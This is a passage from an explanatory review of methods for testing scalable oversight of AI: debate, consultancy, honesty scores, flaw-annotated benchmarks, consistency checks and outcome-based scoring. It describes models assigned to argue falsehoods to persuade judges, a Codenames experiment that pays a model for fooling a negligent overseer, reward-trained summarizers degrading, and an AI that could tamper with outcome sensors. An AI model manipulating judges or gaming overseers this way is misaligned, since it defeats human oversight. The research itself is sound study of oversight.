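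Random assignment also gives researchers enough errors to study. If a model is right on 95 of 100 questions, open consultancy produces only five wrong answers. A judge who catches three of them has caught 60%, with a standard error of about 22 points, so almost any two methods would look alike. Running each question once for each side produces 100 wrong answers and reduces the standard error to about five points. In the discussion, a researcher who had used random assignment added that judges tend to stop paying attention once a model is usually right, so a developer would probably direct their effort toward likely errors, which would bring the mix of answers back toward half right and half wrong.

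Experiments that assign a model an answer to defend can exaggerate how often judges would catch the model's own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught a smaller share of the wrong answers a model had chosen than of those it had been assigned. They suggest that models choose wrong answers mainly on harder questions, while random assignment also produces wrong answers on easy ones.

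Random assignment works well for measuring how judges respond to wrong answers, but it doesn't reliably predict their accuracy in ordinary use. If a study reports accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, readers can estimate ordinary accuracy by weighting the two figures by the error rate they expect, though the figure for wrong answers is probably optimistic.

### A score for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the problem is scoring the judge at all. They define OpenTrust as open consultancy with a judge who always agrees with the consultant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of their mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well without providing any oversight.

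They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs each question twice, with the model defending the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that answer. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1.

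If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, which slightly favors honesty. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. If a more skeptical judge believes the honest model with probability 0.6 and the lying one with probability 0.2, the difference is about 1.10. This judge is less confident in the truth than the first judge but gives the model a much stronger incentive to be honest.

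The researchers tested the score on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the arguing models were stronger models from 2024, some with access to a calculator. The researchers used a squared-error version of the score, which has a maximum of 2, because the logarithmic version becomes infinite when a probability is zero.

| Method | Agent score difference |
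|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but only modestly better than leaving the judge alone. Consultancy did far worse than either. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the consultants also had different instructions. Their prompt said that their arguments didn't have to be correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge, whereas the models that gave a single argument had to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. With one judge model and 100 easy problems, the results mainly show that the score is usable.

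A high difference doesn't guarantee good decisions. A judge who believes true answers with probability 0.02 and false ones with probability 0.01 produces a difference of about 0.69, more than twice that of the judge in the first example, yet rejects almost everything. The score is best for someone who wants to use the judge's approval as a training reward, because training depends on which behavior earns more. Someone who has to act on the judge's verdict still needs the judge to be accurate.

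The score also requires an answer key, because the experimenter must know which answer is true to assign the sides. It also assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies without being told to. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a method might do well in such tests only because the tests use subjects where the truth is available.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

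None of these scores depends on why the judge reached a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives an example from a pilot on mathematics. A proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio and assumed that one particular sequence of numbers would produce it. The critic accepted this assumption without checking it, then confirmed the arithmetic. The final number was correct, so the argument got full marks on the benchmark even though a crucial step was untested. The researchers therefore left mathematics problems of this kind out of their main experiments.

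Grading reasons requires a key that records where each solution goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* provides one for medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban. For GPQA Diamond, experts wrote a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one for each question. For medicine, the researchers chose exam questions that a model was likely to get wrong, and experts marked the mistakes it made. For a set of mathematics problems, the researchers asked models to insert errors, then reviewed the errors by hand. In law, surgery and Lojban, experts judged every sentence.

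The researchers gave these solutions to leading models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to label each solution as correct or flawed and explain any error. A Claude model then compared that explanation with the expert's.

| Material | Best model at spotting flawed solutions (F1) | Best model at naming the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 93.7 | 80.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.9 | 69.1% |
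| University mathematics | 87.2 | 87.4% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 97.0 | 76.8% |

The two columns use different measures, so the gaps between them are only rough. Comparisons between models are more informative. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but noticeably worse at explaining what was wrong.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. For example, an argument might correctly call a program broken but blame a line that works. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers in 26%. Grading may explain part of the difficulty, because programmers often described the errors differently. But both models and people also missed subtle mistakes when the conclusion was right, which suggests that a correct conclusion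 makes flaws in an argument harder to notice.

A judge's reasons for rejecting solutions affect whether a method will work on other tasks. Suppose two methods each lead a judge to reject 80 of 100 flawed solutions. Both methods get the same accuracy score, but the judge names the real error in 75 of the rejected solutions with one method and in 40 with the other. If many of the rejections where the judge didn't name the real error came from a habit such as distrusting short solutions, the judge would miss those errors on a task where wrong solutions are as long as right ones.

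Annotated errors can also show why a debate method gets less accurate as questions get harder. Judges may find the arguments difficult to follow, or debaters may be winning by objecting to sound steps. A developer who rewards the winners teaches models to mislead only in the second case. An experimenter who knows where the real error is can check whether the winning debater pointed to it.

*FindTheFlaws* tested models working alone, so it doesn't show whether grading reasons would change the ranking of oversight methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides some evidence that it would. It reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent checking. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge had checked the solution in 82% of these verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, where it often just summarized what the critic had written. The judge's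 macro-F1 was almost the same with both methods (78 and 79), so the scores alone don't reveal this difference.

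## Can oversight be tested where there is no answer key?

Nobody can write an answer key in advance for a business plan, a safety assessment or a piece of original research, let alone mark where each attempt goes wrong. Researchers must instead score oversight by other means, such as an expert's rating, a check for contradictions or the eventual outcome. This substitute may miss the same errors as the overseer, in which case a method that leaves those errors in place will appear to work.

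### Experts who rate the finished work

Cotra's original design needs no answer key, because the non-experts try to match a model that experts have already trained with their own feedback. A simpler option is to have people rate the finished work. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries and showed these critiques to human evaluators, who found flaws they would otherwise have missed. But nobody had a complete list of the flaws, so the evaluators' own judgment decided what counted as one, and a critique could score well by sounding right. Scoring was more reliable for some summaries that people had made misleading on purpose, because the researchers knew these contained flaws.

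In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra discussed a 2020 project in which researchers used people's ratings to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posts' writers had supplied, but Cotra noted that they didn't really go beyond what the raters could evaluate. When the researchers trained the model too hard on predicted ratings, it produced repetitive and offensive summaries.

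Better-informed raters could evaluate more tasks. For example, researchers who have studied a question in an unpublished paper could judge attempts at the same question by non-specialists working with an AI assistant. But they might undervalue a sound approach that differed from their own.

An examiner could also question the overseers instead of rating the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors ask the people responsible for AI-written research to explain it without AI help. The people questioned would need to thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, but wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop until they had fixed the problem. Such an audit should expose someone who approved a result without understanding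 it, but not a mistaken assumption that the researchers and auditors share.

### Writing down what the user wants

Experts may rate work highly even when it isn't what the user wanted. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by setting the user's wishes before the conversation began and hiding them from the model.

The task was to plan a website. A user starts with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and ends up with a product requirements document, which lists what the site must do. The system splits the plan into a tree of small decisions and asks about them one at a time. Users mostly pick or rank options, but can also say they don't know or don't care. After each topic, the system uses the answers to revise the remaining questions. A judge compares the finished document with a checklist drawn from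 the hidden target, and the score is the share of requirements the document meets.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues advertise a 54% improvement, which is Gemini's gain over free conversation. But with Gemini, free conversation did worse than no conversation. Gemini's gain over Google's coding tool, which wrote the document straight from the request, is 19%. The same comparison for Claude shows a gain of less than 4%.

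The GPT-5 figures also look inconsistent. The overall gain over free conversation is 0.167, but none of the document's five parts gained more than 0.128. An average of the parts shouldn't rise by more than the part that rose most. The structured questions still helped in all five parts, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

Models played nearly every role in the main experiment. A model wrote the target documents from information about real websites, and a model also wrote the checklists. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user, and Qwen3-235B played the expert judge. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because Claude and GPT-5 wouldn't say "I don't know" or "I don't care" when they played a beginner.

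To check the simulated user, the researchers had people answer some of the same questions. These people agreed with one another 72% of the time. Where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 matched their preference only 68% of the time. One hired non-expert also worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the scores rose as they answered more questions. No human expert supervised a model for comparison, so the claim that non-experts produced "expert-level" documents has little support. Even at the best average score, a third of the requirements were unmet.

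The hidden target is an answer key for one person's wishes, and a mistake in it wouldn't show up in the score. DeepSeek-R1 had the whole target in its prompt, so it already had answers to questions that a real beginner might be considering for the first time. People often change their minds when they see their options, and the checklist would count that as an error. It also gives no credit for a good feature that the target omits. The business owner who needs a contract could use this kind of test only after working out what a good contract should contain, which is much of what the owner needs help with.

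### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody knows the whole answer but several people each know part of it. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each in a different specialist's field. For each case, the researcher picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the diagnosis belongs to that field. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the answer, and if the specialist says no, that rules out one of the three wrong options, each with equal probability. Among the cases where the specialist says no, a wrong answer from the model therefore has a one-in-three chance of being the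 option ruled out, so the model's error rate is three times the rate at which its answer is ruled out.

For K options, let q be the share of these cases in which the model avoided the eliminated option. Then:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If specialists rule out one option in each of 300 cases and the model chose that option in 30 of them, q is 0.90. With four options per question, the model's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%. That is about 90 errors in total, including the 30 that specialists caught.

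The method is less precise because it uses weaker information. At 70% accuracy, 300 such judgments give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for 300 full answers. A researcher would need about 3.9 times as many judgments to match the precision of the full answers. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, they would need 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tried the estimator on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On questions from a medical licensing exam, 300 eliminated options gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same figure as the full answer key gave. On MMLU-Pro, which has more options per question, the average was 77%, compared with 78% from the full key. But the three estimates had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so any one of them could have been far from the true figure.

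The researchers generated the judgments from the benchmarks' answer keys rather than from specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. Their reliability matters because the formula multiplies specialists' mistakes along with the model's. If 2% of the eliminated options were actually correct, a model with 70% accuracy would choose the eliminated option in about 11.2% of cases instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy would fall to 66.4%. With 16 options, the formula multiplies the same kind of mistake by 15.

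The estimator could score an overseer's choices as easily as a model's, so researchers could compare oversight methods without a full answer key. If each method had its own set of four-option questions and overseers were right about 70% of the time, a five-point lead would need about 2,600 judgments per method to reach two standard errors, compared with about 670 if the full answers were known. The result would also be an average, so most of the wrong answers would remain unidentified.

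Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for open-ended problems that nobody can turn into a list of options. The method also depends on the right answer belonging to one specialist's field. If a patient's illness comes from two conditions interacting, every specialist might correctly say that the illness doesn't belong to their field alone.

### Looking for contradictions

A researcher can run a consistency check without knowing the correct answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this into a general test. The researcher finds questions whose true answers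 must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation.

One test without an answer key used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Nobody can say what the right rating is for most positions, but an amateur can see that some pairs of positions should have the same one. For example, rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The rating also shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move.

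| Pair of positions | Pairs tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after turning or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Before and after the players swap sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

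Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move. Having Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling, so a low failure rate on random positions can make a system seem more consistent than it is.

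Researchers can run the same consistency test on overseers' decisions. Suppose an overseer judges 100 claims, each in two wordings. The overseer gives the same wrong answer to both wordings of 15 claims, contradicts themselves on 10 and is right about the other 75. That makes 40 wrong answers out of 200, or 80% accuracy. The test finds the 10 contradictions but misses the 30 errors on the first 15 claims. If a persuasive assistant then convinces the overseer of the wrong answer for both wordings of the 10 claims with contradictory answers, the contradictions disappear and accuracy falls to 75%. A researcher who ranked oversight methods by consistency would count this as an improvement.

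Some contradictions matter more than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures them by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, whatever happens. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit under the paper's betting rules works out as:

profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite loses about one cent on a market with a one-dollar stake, just enough to fail the paper's test. A forecaster who gives 99% and 11% also exceeds 100% by ten points but loses nearly six cents, because the measure penalizes errors more heavily near certainty. A forecaster can pass the test after giving 90% to an event that never happens, as long as they give 10% to its opposite.

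### A second model's surprise

Two models can also disagree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures this by having one model answer a question and a second model assign a probability to each token of the answer in turn, without writing anything itself. These probabilities are combined into a score called perplexity, which is higher when the tokens are less likely. If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1/√(0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10.

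Gorbett and Jana tested this on small open models, measuring how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, the second model's surprise averaged 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, though, one model's surprise at its own answers was sometimes the better guide.

The second model didn't have to be much stronger than the first. On MMLU, the researchers found no clear relation between the gap in ability between the two models and how well the signal worked, and they suggest that differences in how developers built the models matter more. This is encouraging for oversight, where the checker is usually weaker than the model it checks. But the signal can't reveal an error that both models learned from the same web pages. The researchers also needed answer keys to measure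 how well the signal worked, so nobody could calculate a figure like that 73% for a task without one.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions have no answer today but will have one later. Cotra suggested using such questions to test oversight of a model that picks stocks better than any person. One copy of the model would learn from feedback from financial analysts who had the best available AI assistance. Another would learn from data on which stocks rose over a year. If the first did about as well as the second, the analysts' oversight would probably have drawn out most of what the model could do.

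Researchers could compare oversight methods in the same way by having overseers forecast events with a model's help and scoring the forecasts when the events resolve. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. Overseers who say 70% will average 0.21, and overseers who say 80% will average 0.22. Luck changes the score on each event by far more than 0.01, so a researcher would need about 340 unrelated events for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the events take a year to resolve, developers may have replaced the model by then.

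Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if the suspect is in jail. Other outcomes can be observed but don't show what caused them. The result of a chess game shows who played better overall but not which moves were mistakes. Similarly, a model might happen to cause no trouble in a given year even if its safety assessment was badly wrong.

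Results from everyday use could help, but there may be none to study yet. Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production.

Cotra wanted to use outcomes only as a check during research, and found it "scary" to rely on them entirely to train superhuman models. A sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes. Researchers who had always relied on outcomes would then have no practice in judging the work itself.

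### Giving experts the same help

When a model surpasses the best experts, they can no longer grade its work unaided, but they still know more than other people. Cotra proposed having two groups, top analysts and ordinary people, each train a copy of the stock-picking model with the same AI assistants and the same ways of breaking questions into parts. If the assistance is good enough, the overseers' own knowledge shouldn't matter much, and the two copies should behave alike.

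A large difference between the two groups' models would show that the ordinary people's oversight still lacked something. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models would also match if both groups accepted whatever the assistant told them. Researchers could partly guard against this by giving the groups different assistants, or by deliberately making the assistant wrong in some cases and counting how often each group noticed.

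Her most speculative suggestion was to look inside the model. Researchers would first build tools that help professional Go players learn from AlphaGo Zero, and could measure success by whether the players improved. Analysts could later use the same kind of tool to examine whether the stock-picking model was really trying to choose the right stocks. A tool that works on a Go program might still fail on a different kind of model, as the probe did in Wen and colleagues' study.

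### Overseers with known flaws

Researchers can also invent a task where they know the truth exactly and give a simulated overseer whatever flaws they want to study. One team did this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A Llama 2 model saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a clue. A program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it guessed a bad one. The true score was the number of good words the program guessed.

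The overseer was another program, which judged clues by comparing two words at a time. A careful overseer always worked out the right score, but a negligent one ignored some of the bad words, so it could overrate a clue that would lead the guesser to one of them.

The team trained the model with three oversight methods. In the first, the overseer predicted the score without help. In consultancy, the model listed the words it was aiming at, so the overseer didn't have to go through all the good words. In the critique method, a second model also warned that the guesser would pick a particular bad word before one of the targets, so the overseer didn't have to search the bad words either. Critiques fully made up for an overseer's negligence, though the researchers acknowledge that their code guaranteed this. Neither consultancy nor critiques helped an overseer with a biased sense of how similar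 two words were.

An oversight method may do well simply because the model never tried to exploit it. The team therefore paid the model extra for fooling the overseer:

reward = overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − careful overseer's score)

Suppose both overseers give an honest clue 3 points, while the negligent one gives a misleading clue 2.9 and the careful one gives it 2. Without the extra reward, the honest clue scores higher. With α at 0.375, the 0.9-point gap between the overseers raises the misleading clue's score to 2.9 + 0.375 × 0.9, or about 3.24, so training favors it.

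In the plain version, with an overseer who ignored one of the four bad words, this incentive lowered the true score by about 0.65 points but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so someone watching the overseer's score would have noticed almost nothing. Consultancy was harder to exploit. Even with a more negligent overseer and twice the incentive, the true score fell by only about 0.3.

These results apply to the flaws the team programmed. Real people get tired, trust confident writing and look for evidence that they are right, and nobody has a full list of such weaknesses. The researchers suggest that anyone who expects a method to work on a real task should say which weakness it compensates for and why it would also do so in that task. For instance, if an assistant reads a proposed law and predicts its effects, a person still has to decide whether those effects are what they wanted,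 and they can still make errors in that decision.

Developers could apply a similar idea to their own systems by planting faults. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company directs an AI to sabotage experiments and checks whether its oversight system catches the sabotage. The company would know the right answer for every planted fault, but would learn little about faults nobody thought to plant.

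### Do methods keep their ranking?

With these substitutes, researchers could test whether the best oversight method on checkable tasks is also the best on those without answer keys. No published study appears to have run the same methods on both kinds of task and compared the rankings. Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, all with answer keys. Zhou and colleagues used only one open-ended task.

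A suitable experiment could use contracts. For the checkable task, overseers without legal training would judge a model's responses to questions with settled answers, such as whether a clause lets a tenant leave early. For the fuzzy task, they would judge the same model's advice on whether a particular tenant should sign. The researchers would randomly assign each overseer one method to use for both tasks, such as open consultancy, debate or reading the relevant clauses without any arguments. A control group would work unaided.

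The two tasks should otherwise be as similar as possible. Overseers should accept or reject a single answer in both, because listed options help some methods more than others. The model's error rate and the accuracy of unaided overseers should also be similar across the two tasks. Otherwise, a method might do better on one task only because that task left more room for improvement.

Several lawyers would judge the fuzzy answers separately. They would have plenty of time and a statement of what each tenant wants, but wouldn't know what the overseers had decided. The researchers would keep the lawyers' verdicts and the key for the checkable questions sealed until every overseer had finished. Participants then couldn't learn from feedback, as they could in the 2022 chat experiment, and the researchers couldn't adjust a method or exclude people after seeing the scores. They would also decide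 beforehand how to compare the methods, and report results separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong.

With 200 judgments per method on each task and accuracy around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 4.6 points. That sample is large enough to detect a ten-point reversal, where one method leads by ten points on one task and trails by ten on the other. Detecting a five-point reversal would take about 670 judgments per method on each task. Both samples would need to be larger if each overseer contributes many judgments.

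The lawyers will make mistakes too, probably more often on the fuzzy task. If they are wrong about 20% of the answers, and their mistakes are independent of the overseers', a true ten-point lead will look like six points. Such mistakes shrink a lead but don't reverse it on average, so a smaller lead on the fuzzy task would prove little, while a clear reversal would be strong evidence that the ranking had changed. This reasoning fails if the lawyers share mistakes with the overseers who used one of the methods, for instance because polished arguments impress both.

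Researchers could also use the sealed key to test the substitutes. Before opening it, they would rank the methods on the checkable questions using each substitute separately (expert ratings, contradictions and a second model's surprisal). If one of these rankings matched the key's, they would have some reason to trust that substitute on the fuzzy questions. For tasks that even experts judge badly, they could add forecasts whose outcomes become known after the overseers have finished, so that at least part of the score didn't depend on anyone's opinion.
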